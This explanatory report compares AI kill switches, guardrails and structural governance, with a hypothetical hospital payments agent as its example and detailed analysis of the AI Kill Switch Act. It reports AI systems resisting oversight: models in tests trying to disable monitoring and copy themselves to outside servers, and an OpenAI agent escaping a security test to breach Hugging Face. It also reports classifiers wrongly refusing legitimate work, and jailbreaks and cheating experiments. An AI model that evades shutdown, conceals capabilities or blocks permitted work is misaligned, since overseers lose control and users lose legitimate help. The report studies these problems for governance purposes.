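# Guardrails and kill switches versus structural governance of AI: which policy levers keep AI deployment steerable

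## What guardrails, kill switches and structural governance are

Guardrails, kill switches and structural governance are ways to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems under human control after companies and public bodies deploy them. A guardrail is a technical limit on what a model says or does, built into the model or placed around it. A kill switch is any mechanism that can quickly slow, suspend or shut down an AI system, at any level from software to electrical power. Structural governance is the set of rules on how organisations deploy AI, how much others depend on it, and which institutions can oversee and change it.

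Since mid-2026, US lawmakers have proposed requiring a kill switch for frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Some skeptics would put the effort into better guardrails instead. Others think a switch matters less than the conditions under which people come to rely on AI, and some object to giving a government any power to turn AI off.

### A payments agent in a hospital

Much of the worry behind the proposals concerns agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions through software tools, often over many steps. Representative Ted Lieu of California, who sponsors one of the federal bills, gave financial transactions as the first example of such actions in a statement that CFO Dive quoted in July 2026. A hypothetical hospital that uses an agent to pay its suppliers can therefore serve as an example.

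When an invoice for surgical gloves arrives by email, the hospital's software sends the text to a model running on the servers of an outside company, the provider. The model returns an instruction to pay a specific amount to a specific account. A program around the model, called a harness, turns that instruction into a request to the hospital's bank and attaches the credentials that the hospital has issued to the agent. A finance officer must first approve any request above $10,000. The model's permissions, its tools and network access, the human approvals, and the connections to the bank and the ledger together make up the deployment architecture.

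Now suppose the provider updates the model, and the agent then pays some invoices twice. Each payment is about $9,000, so no officer sees it.

A guardrail would act at the moment of payment. The model might have been trained to decline an invoice it has already paid. Failing that, a filter in the harness could compare every request with the ledger and block the duplicate. Both work without anyone at the hospital having to step in. But guardrails work best against faults that somebody foresaw, and a determined fraudster may find a jailbreak, which is a way to get the model to do what its guardrails should prevent.

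A kill switch would act once a person decides, or a monitoring program detects, that the agent must stop. It could sit in several places, which *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls intervention levels. Each level has an owner with technical control over it, who may not be the model's developer. In the example, the hospital owns the credentials and can revoke them. The provider can close the hospital's account, or stop inference (the running of the model to produce answers) for every customer at once. A network operator can block one internet address or many, and whoever runs the data centre can disconnect a single chip or the whole building. *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Scribner, 2026) describes an existing tool from Salesforce's MuleSoft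 that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or an entire company account, and then blocks the credentials that the agent needs.

These options differ mainly in what else they stop. Revoking the credentials affects one agent in one hospital. Cutting the power to a data centre also halts the work of every other customer there, and it may not stop the agent if the provider runs the same model in a second data centre. Feldgoise and colleagues generalise that a broader intervention may cause more collateral damage. A provider or data centre where one party can cut off many users is a choke point. Not every system has one. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them on their own machines. If the hospital ran its agent this way, the hospital could shut it down but no provider could.

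Structural rules would have applied months earlier. A regulator might require human approval for all large payments and a random sample of small ones, give an outside auditor the right to inspect the agent's logs, or limit how many hospitals in a region may rely on one provider. The most useful rule here is probably to require a fallback, meaning a tested way to continue the work when the AI system is off. For example, clerks could pay the bills by hand for one day each quarter.

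In the agent's first month the hospital hardly needs such a rule, because the clerks who used to do the job still work there. Three years later they have left, and the hospital's infrastructure dependence has grown without anyone deciding that it should. Infrastructure dependence is the degree to which essential work fails or becomes costly when an AI system or its provider is unavailable. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) warned businesses that a kill switch could disrupt daily operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for a shutdown.

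### Steerability

All these measures aim at steerability, the ability of accountable people to stop, restrict, correct or replace an AI system in time and at a cost they can bear. Steerability consists of four abilities: noticing a fault, deciding to act, carrying out the decision and bearing its cost. These four abilities are this report's own yardstick and do not come from a law or a technical standard. The closest technical counterpart is *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a specification from the international standards body ISO. Its scope includes the observability of a system's state, the transfer of control and the cost of that transfer. Steerability also covers the organisation around the system, including who is on duty, who has authority and who pays.

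The hospital notices a duplicate payment when somebody compares the payments with the invoices. A daily check would catch the first duplicate at a loss of about $9,000. If the agent makes two duplicate payments a day and the check comes after 30 days, the loss is $540,000.

Deciding to suspend an agent depends partly on who has the authority. The clerk who finds the duplicates may have it, or it may belong only to the finance director, who may be unreachable. The decision also takes nerve. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a Scientific American article of September 2026, Hall reports that Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, thinks people would have to judge when a shutdown is warranted, potentially before they have all the information. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that such controls depend on companies settling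 in advance how they will respond. Feldgoise and colleagues give an idea of what there is to settle: where the incident originates, which intervention would end it with the least disruption, who owns that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify afterwards that it worked.

How hard it is to carry out the decision depends on how far the system has spread. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall that a local cut-off amounts to unplugging a cable, but that doing anything similar globally would be almost impossible. The hospital's agent would be easy to cut off.

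This hospital would most likely fail at coping with the consequences of a shutdown. Without a fallback, suppliers go unpaid while the agent is off, and deliveries eventually slow down. A finance director who expects this will want more evidence before suspending the agent. Vermeer sees the same problem across the industry, where companies have an incentive not to use even an easily built kill switch, because a shutdown disrupts their operations and puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

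A gap in any one of these abilities can defeat the others. A hospital with an excellent switch will keep paying twice if nobody checks the ledger. If the staff revoke the agent's credentials and it carries on anyway, the hospital has a worse problem called loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intent and they cannot promptly stop or correct it.

Stopping the agent is only one way to steer it, and may be a poor response to the double payments. The staff could restrict the agent by lowering its approval limit from $10,000 to $500, so that an officer sees nearly every payment and work continues more slowly. They could also correct the fault by adding the missing ledger check, or replace the model with the version from before the update, if the provider still offers it. In each case the suppliers still get paid. Even the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch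 Act* (2026) includes graduated measures, from throttling a system or disabling one capability to moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. A full stop makes more sense when the harm is severe, or when nobody yet understands the fault and every further action may add to the harm.

### Where the categories overlap

The three categories overlap. A law that requires a company to keep a kill switch is an institutional rule about a technical device, so it belongs to structural governance as much as to engineering. The hospital's $10,000 limit is a guardrail because it is a setting in the harness, but it is also structural because it determines which payments need a human being. Nitzberg's suggestion for data-centre chips mixes the two even more. Each chip would keep running only if it received a message from "the authorities" every minute. Engineers could design the chip, but somebody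 would have to decide who those authorities are and who they answer to.

Writers on AI governance also use the words in different ways. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025), written for regulated fields such as health care and finance, has guardrails as one of its headings. But it also calls human oversight "a fundamental guardrail" and places fallback and rollback procedures under safety. By the definitions above, a rule requiring oversight or a fallback is structural, and a rollback to an earlier version is a way of replacing or correcting a system.

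Policymakers tend to combine the levers. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) lists two proposals under consideration. One would require an emergency shutoff for frontier models, and the other would embed independent third parties in frontier AI companies to verify their safety frameworks and assess their safety evaluations. The dispute is therefore mostly about which lever deserves the political effort and which one fails without the others.

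### The emergency stop in machinery

The kill switch is much older than AI. On a lathe or an escalator, it is the red button that somebody presses when the usual way of switching off would take too long. An ordinary shutdown follows an orderly sequence that leaves the machine undamaged, while an emergency stop halts it as fast as possible, even at the risk of damaging it, because preventing injury matters more than protecting equipment. Designers keep the control simple enough for a panicking bystander to use. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that refineries and chemical plants automate the idea with safety systems that halt a process when they detect hazardous conditions.

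Bumpus and O’Donovan, safety consultants who summarise the international standard on emergency stops, distinguish two ways to stop a machine. A category 0 stop immediately removes power from the machine's moving parts, while a category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest and then removes it. The hospital's agent can be stopped in similar ways. Revoking its credentials in the middle of a batch resembles a category 0 stop. It is quick, but it may leave some payments sent, others unsent and a ledger that matches neither. Letting the agent finish and record the current payment before it shuts down is closer to a category 1 stop, though this may send one more duplicate payment.

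The European Union's machinery regulation of 2023 requires machines to have a normal stop control that brings them safely to rest, as well as emergency stop devices, which must be "a backup to other safeguarding measures and not a substitute for them". It exempts machines from the emergency stop requirement if such a device would not lessen the risk, for instance because it would not shorten the stopping time. Where machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to halt related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. Releasing the emergency stop must not restart the machine, only permit a restart.

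Much of this transfers easily to AI. The "related equipment" of a payments agent would include the transfers already waiting in the bank's queue, and a sensible hospital would want a person to approve the restart. The single button transfers less well. Nitzberg told Hall that a factory has one big switch, but that for AI the switch is still more aspiration than reality. Scribner explains that powerful AI systems run across multiple computers, so there is no single plug to pull. The trade-off also differs, because a factory's emergency stop sacrifices equipment and output to protect people, while a stop that saves a hospital's money may delay its drugs, so people may be harmed either way.

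### How the dispute became prominent in 2026

Kill switches became a political subject within a few months. In June, Anthropic's model Fable 5 was suspended after an order from the US Commerce Department. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarising an essay by Alan Rozenshtein, treated the suspension as a case of great government power without a coherent legal framework. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act within days of the disclosure.

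In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress, and according to Hall the company's co-founder Jack Clark then raised the idea of mandatory kill switches. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported on 14 September that the British government had rejected calls for one. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California issued an executive order on AI safety. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) traced the order's kill switch to a bill that Newsom had vetoed in 2024. The order does not mandate a kill switch. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* describes it as asking experts to consider one alongside independent audits.

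Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, cite a September poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted a pause in development. In October, they complained that lawmakers were calling for kill switches while it remained unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

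## The case for a mandatory kill switch

Supporters of a mandatory kill switch argue that people need a last resort because every other safeguard can fail, and that AI companies will not reliably build or use one without a legal duty. Their best-known proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which Lieu and Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It would require large AI companies to maintain a switch and let the federal government order them to use it. Each part needs its own argument, because someone could support requiring a switch but oppose giving officials control of it.

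### Why supporters want a legal duty

In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and that powerful systems can go rogue or even resist human intervention. Moran wants AI to keep advancing and describes the bill as stewardship, meaning that people should keep the ability to control the technology they build. By August, Lieu thought the matter urgent. He said in an interview that advanced closed-weight models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, were already hacking other companies (*‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

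Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, supports the bill partly because advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves onto outside servers. These tests suggest that other safeguards can fail, which is a reason to have a kill switch as a last resort. But a model that can get past its monitors might also get past the switch, and Scribner reports that researchers do not yet know whether humans can stop a system designed to evade them. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that are merely faulty, like the hospital's payments agent, or that resist clumsily. It is weaker for systems that resist well, although even there a switch seems better than nothing.

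The need for a legal duty is less obvious. Scribner found AI companies already building emergency brakes. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will release products faster and win customers from those who can't. If that is right, competition should lead companies to build kill switches without a law.

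The market would probably supply some kill switches without a mandate, since a hospital will pay for a way to stop its own agent. But a runaway agent may harm people who have no contract with the developer and so no way to demand a switch. The developer then bears the whole cost of a shutdown and gets only part of the benefit, which is a standard reason for regulation. Competition makes the problem worse because, as Vermeer noted, a shutdown puts a company behind its rivals. Requiring all large developers to build a switch would remove the disadvantage of building one. A company that used its switch would still lose business, which is one reason some supporters want the government to be able to order a shutdown.

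Some people in the AI industry support a mandate, including Anthropic's Jack Clark. A developer that already intends to build a switch has a reason to prefer a mandate, because it would bind competitors too.

Connor Leahy, US executive director of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, argues on national security grounds that the government must be able to shut down AI systems that threaten the country. He calls the bill a step in the right direction and says that the risk of human extinction needs more work. Lieu's office says that when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models over their hacking capabilities, it "had to awkwardly use an export law". If officials are going to stop AI systems anyway, a statute with a stated trigger and a right of appeal is probably better than improvisation, though opponents of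 any such state power would dispute the premise.

The office also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. This is strong evidence that voters support requiring companies to have a switch, but weaker evidence that they support the more contentious proposal of letting the government order its use.

### Which switch, and who controls it

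A law that requires a kill switch must specify which kind. Feldgoise and colleagues describe levels of intervention that are a rough guide to the options, though they do not exactly match the engineering layers of AI.

The table below lists a narrow and a broad action at each level for the hospital's payments agent, along with the duties H.R. 9917 would create.

| Level | Who controls it | Narrow action | Broad action | Duty under H.R. 9917 |
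|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and power | Data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Disconnect the whole building | None for a firm that only rents out machines |
| Network | Network operator | Block one internet address for a while | Cut the connections between many addresses | None |
| Model service | Provider | Suspend the hospital's account | Stop the model for every customer | Yes, if the provider meets the bill's thresholds |
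| Software around the model | Hospital or harness maker | Revoke the agent's credentials | Block the harness wherever it runs | Usually none |

Which switch to use depends on the incident. For a criminal misusing a commercial model, Feldgoise and colleagues list narrow responses, such as restricting access to the provider's programming interface, blocking the harness the criminal uses or filtering internet addresses. An agent that has escaped containment without its deployer's knowledge is much harder to stop and may require a combination of broader switches and more coordination between their owners. A serious enough incident may also justify more disruption.

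Political feasibility also varies. Few people will object if a provider suspends one account under its terms of service, but many would object to disconnecting a data centre.

Supporters of H.R. 9917 often have an escaped agent in mind, but the bill places its duties at the level of the model service, where a switch works best against a misused account or a faulty product. Stopping inference on the provider's servers should also stop an escaped agent that still depends on them. If the agent has found somewhere else to run, the bill gives no instructions to the data-centre and network operators who could stop it.

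### What H.R. 9917 would require

Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, an AI system is "covered technology" if its development used computing power that would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. Because the test uses market prices, a company that owns its chips cannot avoid the threshold by showing that it paid less. The bill applies to a company only if it operates the system, or a product that incorporates it, and offers it to third parties through a hosted service or something similar. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts those who offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

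The hospital would have no duties, because it does not offer its agent to anyone else. The agent's provider might have duties. A large software vendor that builds a frontier model into medical products might also have them, if those products earned enough.

The revenue test is odd for a law about the newest and most capable systems because it depends on the previous year's sales. Read literally, the $500 million must come from the covered technology itself. A model released in March would have earned nothing the year before, so the duties would not apply to it until the following January, by which time the company may have replaced it. A regulator might avoid this by treating all of a company's large models as one technology. The bill also requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to update both definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

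Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule that requires each covered company to maintain the ability to do four things:

- stop inference
- end users' access
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down.

The bill does not define "shut down" or explain how it differs from stopping inference. The Secretary must consider requiring the bill's graduated measures as well, but could decide against them. The Secretary must also consider the risk of a measure disrupting critical infrastructure.

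The bill does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown. The department would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. It could investigate and issue subpoenas, but the bill requires it to verify a stop only after it has ordered one. A company could therefore find out during an emergency that its switch does not work. The penalties may not prevent this either, because a technical defect does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. Requiring companies to test the switch every few months would fix much of this at modest cost.

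Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill recognises four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
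- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The bill defines loss of control more broadly than usual, including incidents in which the operators could still stop the system. An agent that changes a safety restriction without authorisation would qualify even if an engineer reversed the change a minute later. This breadth seems reasonable for a reporting duty, because near misses are informative. It is more questionable as grounds for a federal order, although any order must be proportionate to the incident.

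Fifteen days is long enough to write a useful account of what went wrong, but too long for a report to serve as a warning. California's 2025 frontier AI law has the same 15-day period but shortens it to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. H.R. 9917 does not shorten the period for such incidents. It also exempts the nonpublic information in these reports from disclosure under freedom of information laws, so outside researchers would learn little from them.

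The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, can order a shutdown only after determining that a covered incident has occurred. The Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but does not need their agreement. A credible risk can trigger the graduated measures that a company may have to be able to take, but it does not by itself permit a shutdown order. The bill is therefore narrower than Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggested when he praised it for letting the government act when a deployed system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

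A company under an order must preserve the model's weights (its trained parameters) and its operating records, notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance by audit or inspection and reports to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The request to the Secretary does not suspend the order, and it counts as denied if the Secretary does not respond within five days. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for turning the system back on. European machinery law, by comparison, addresses what should happen when someone releases an emergency stop.

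A company that violates the provisions on orders could pay a fine of up to $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day. The deterrent effect depends on the company's revenue. A company that earns $500 million a year from its system takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine is almost 15 times its daily revenue. One that earns $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day. A full shutdown would cost that company far more in lost sales than the fine for refusing, and a week of maximum fines would equal about one day's revenue. The Secretary could also refer the case to the Attorney General, who could sue. For the largest companies, a court order is probably the more serious threat.

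### How the bill fits the incidents behind it

The bill as written may not cover the Hugging Face breach or the halting of Anthropic's models, although Lieu's office presents it as a response to both.

The breach began when OpenAI's agent went rogue during a security test, according to a company statement reported by Rozen (2026) in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*. MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, also places the escape in internal evaluations. But the bill's definitions of a covered incident and of loss of control both exclude events that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means a deliberate search for a system's weaknesses. On a plain reading, the bill would not have required OpenAI to report the breach or allowed the Secretary to order a shutdown because of it.

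A government lawyer could reasonably reply that the test ended when the agent escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and an agent that is breaking into another company has left that environment. This reply is weaker for "other structured testing", which the bill neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. A court might rule either way, and it would be better to settle the question before an emergency.

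There is a further obstacle if OpenAI had not yet released the model, because a company has duties only for technology that it makes available to third parties and that has already earned large revenues. A model available only to the developer's own staff meets neither condition, however capable it is. Developers test their newest models internally before selling them, so the exclusion could apply to the systems whose behaviour people understand least.

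The exclusion for testing has a sensible purpose. Researchers deliberately provoke bad behaviour to find it before customers do, and a developer that had to report every successful provocation might run fewer tests. Congress could keep this protection but exclude only conduct that stays inside the test environment. It could also extend the duties to large models a company runs internally. Neither change looks difficult, and without them the bill poorly addresses the event its sponsors cite.

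Lieu's office says the government acted on Anthropic's models because their hacking capabilities were so advanced. Under H.R. 9917, a dangerous capability is not a covered incident unless the system conceals it or something else goes wrong. If officials had learned of the capability before any harm occurred, the bill would not have let them order a stop, and they would probably have used the export law again.

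### Other proposals in Congress and California

The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the AI Emergency Button Act, proposed by Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would require a kill switch from anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States. The companies, not the government, would be responsible for activating it. Kennedy's worst case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems until people can no longer control them effectively.

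This version avoids most objections to state power and leaves the decision with the people who know the system best, but they also lose the most money from a shutdown. Kennedy's bill would therefore make companies build a switch but does little to ensure they use it.

On 16 September Kennedy sought unanimous consent for the bill, a shortcut that any single senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it. Paul thought Congress should understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected as another delay. Cost and revenue thresholds like those in H.R. 9917 would address much of Paul's concern, since few medical products would reach them. On 15 September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy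 will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators did not expect Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence or Josh Hawley's safety bill to advance.

Feldgoise and colleagues also cite a separate House bill from Representative Tom Kean of New Jersey and a Senate bill, S. 5417, which is probably Kennedy's. They say only some of the proposals would let officials order a shutdown. In mid-November, when they wrote, the federal measures were still proposals. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

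California's order of 18 September 2026 is more cautious than its publicity suggests. It directs the state's Government Operations Agency to speed up the implementation of recent AI oversight laws, according to MyNewsLA's *Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). An executive order instructs state agencies, so requiring private companies to have a kill switch would take further legal steps.

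The Governor of California named four members of the expert panel: Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and the professors Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. They work mainly on technology policy and governance, and will consult technical researchers. Goldman said the hardest questions are who verifies a developer's safety claims and whether a model can be reliably shut down. Nelson's statement focused on independent verification, auditing and transparency and did not mention a switch. The panel may well recommend a switch and outside inspectors to check that it works, which would fill one of the larger gaps in H.R. 9917.

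### Earlier duties to stop AI systems

Kuang reports that alarm over rogue AI incidents led Newsom to revive parts of an earlier California bill, Senate Bill 1047. That bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown before they began training any model that cost more than $100 million in computing power. Unlike H.R. 9917, it had no revenue threshold and covered training as well as commercial use, so it would have applied to unreleased models. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters, who control the chips and power, to be able to cut off a customer who was training or running such a model.

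Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The first objection also applies to H.R. 9917, whose thresholds depend on cost and sales. On the day of the veto, the Governor of California (2024) announced that leading experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on evidence about what frontier models can do.

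At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them. This is a promise not to start or continue a project, though some press reports called it a kill switch. It does not provide for halting a system that customers already use. The commitments are also voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds, a weakness that supporters of a mandate think a law should fix.

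Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to let a human overseer halt them in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. This resembles the orderly category 1 stop in machinery more than a sudden loss of power. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, for instance in hiring or critical infrastructure, regardless of the computing power behind it. A small program that screens job applicants would need a stop function, while the hospital's payments agent probably would not, even if it ran on a frontier model.

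Whoever oversees a particular system controls the European stop function, so it can halt one employer's hiring software without affecting the provider's other customers. It would be of little use against an agent that had escaped to someone else's servers. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone them to December 2027 for most high-risk uses.

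## The case for guardrails, and how well they hold

A guardrail checks every request or action as it happens, so it can prevent a harm that a kill switch, which does nothing until somebody uses it, would only cut short. It also blocks individual requests while leaving the rest of the service running, as the ledger check would in the hospital.

A guardrail automates three of the four abilities that make up steerability. People decide in advance what counts as a fault, and software then detects it and acts. A shutdown causes severe disruption on rare occasions, whereas a guardrail causes a little every day, mostly to people who have done nothing wrong.

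Developers usually combine several guardrails, an approach called defence in depth. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that each of the model's safeguards is imperfect alone, but argued that together they make the model very difficult to misuse.

### Refusals and training data

The innermost layer is the model's training. Developers reward a model for declining harmful requests until it declines similar ones without any outside check. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but nobody can confirm that it worked by looking at the parameters, so developers have to test the model.

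SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how easily this layer can fail unnoticed. In the weeks before the model's release on 17 November, OpenAI gave SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, several versions with different safeguards. An early version with the separate biological filters switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a corrected version that refused every such request.

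Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout. That is a good argument for using several layers, because the outer ones compensated for the missing one. But an ordinary customer would have seen only refusals, with no sign that a layer had failed. Testers therefore need to switch the layers off one by one, which requires the developer's cooperation.

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model learns less that people could misuse. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the model's weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that removing cyberattack material cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot ran the test itself and that it measured the ability to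 write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The score does not measure how often the model would agree to help a criminal.

The reduction is modest. Moonshot's previous model scored 33%, so the score would have risen by 57.5 points without the removal, which cut that rise by about a sixth. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a further-trained version of the previous model with substantial gains in coding, and much of the skill needed to write exploits probably comes with skill at writing other software. Removal may work better for specialised knowledge that has few other uses. Removal is attractive for downloadable models because it doesn't depend on whoever runs the model keeping a filter on.

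### Classifiers and their mistakes

A classifier here is a smaller AI system that screens requests to a model, and often the model's answers, and blocks those that look dangerous. When a classifier on Fable 5 blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. It wants the classifiers to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk tasks that security professionals do every day, such as developing exploits. It wants them to allow benign work, such as debugging. The fourth group is low-risk tasks that help defenders more than attackers, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. Anthropic would like to allow many of these but blocks a large fraction as a "safety margin", so a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

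Such caution can block many legitimate requests. In an invented example, a classifier screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. It catches 99 of the harmful ones but also blocks 0.5% of the legitimate ones, or about 5,000. About 98% of its blocks are therefore mistakes.

More generally, let p be the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f the share of legitimate requests that it wrongly blocks. The share of blocks that are correct is cp / (cp + f(1 − p)). When p is small enough, most blocks are mistakes even if f is low. If 1% of requests were harmful, the same classifier would make 9,900 correct blocks and 4,950 wrong ones, so only a third of its blocks would be mistakes.

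Whether 5,000 mistakes are too many depends on what the 99 requests would have led to. They are too many if the classifier is stopping rude jokes, but probably acceptable if it is stopping help with biological weapons. A designer can also reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. If a stricter setting caught 99.9% of harmful requests but wrongly blocked 2% of legitimate ones, it would stop about one more harmful request per million and make roughly 15,000 more mistakes.

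Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it had judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then narrowed the block. Staff rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, consulted inside and outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, the number of biology-related requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%. Requests in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve either medicine or weapons were still sent there.

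So developers can greatly reduce mistakes by improving a classifier, without simply letting more requests through. But the announcement gives no before-and-after figures for missed harmful requests, only an assurance that the new classifier still generally catches them.

The mistakes also show up in outside tests. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, dropping it from second place to 94th. In a separate test of agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks the model answered itself and 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted work to the weaker Opus 4.8. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks. Ordinary users presumably ask fewer questions that resemble dangerous science, so they should trigger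 the safeguards less often.

### Account checks

Many mistakes happen because the provider can't tell from a request who sent it. A security tester hired by a bank and a thief trying to rob it may type the same words. An account check verifies a user's identity, employer or purpose, so the provider can then loosen its other guardrails for that user. If 4,000 of the 5,000 wrongly blocked requests in the example came from professionals who could pass such a check, the provider could reduce the number wrongly blocked to 1,000 without changing the classifier.

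Anthropic expects to keep blocking high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it can better ensure that only users it knows are legitimate have access. It already gives a few trusted partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for defensive security work.

These checks are hard to do well. When a US order restricted foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Genuine professionals can also pose a risk. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) discusses five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. A check that only confirmed users were real scientists might have let them all through. Providers therefore still have to monitor verified users, and Anthropic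 does review past usage for patterns of misuse.

### Checks on an agent's actions

An agent's actions matter more than its text. A model that refuses reliably in conversation may still take harmful actions through its tools, according to research cited in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026). A check on actions sits in the harness and can allow, block or delay an action, or pass it to a person.

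Koch proposes a test for which rules belong there. The rule must be clear, software must be able to observe the relevant facts before the action, the interruption must be tolerable, and a later review must come too late to prevent the harm. Koch applies this test to a purchasing agent much like the hospital's. Software can easily confirm that a vendor is on an approved list, or hold any purchase above €5,000 until somebody approves it. It cannot reliably judge whether the agent ranks suppliers fairly, so Koch leaves that to design, audits and human review.

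The hospital's duplicate payments pass Koch's test. The ledger shows which invoices the hospital has already paid, the rule is simple, and the money may be hard to recover. But the check must cover past payments as well as the current one, because each $9,000 transfer looks ordinary by itself. Koch warns more broadly that an agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look harmless.

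Koch also cites the ToolSafe experiment, in which checks on each step cut harmful tool use under attack by 65% on average, while agents completed roughly 10% more of their legitimate tasks. The second result suggests that a good check need not slow useful work. In a company blog post, *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang instructed five frontier models to cheat and found that one fixed rule at the point of tool use reduced successful cheats by roughly 79%.

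In both experiments, between a fifth and a third of the harmful actions or cheats remained. Koch concludes that such checks work best when the agent already has narrow permissions, and that they rarely make a badly designed agent safe.

### How hard the safeguards are to break

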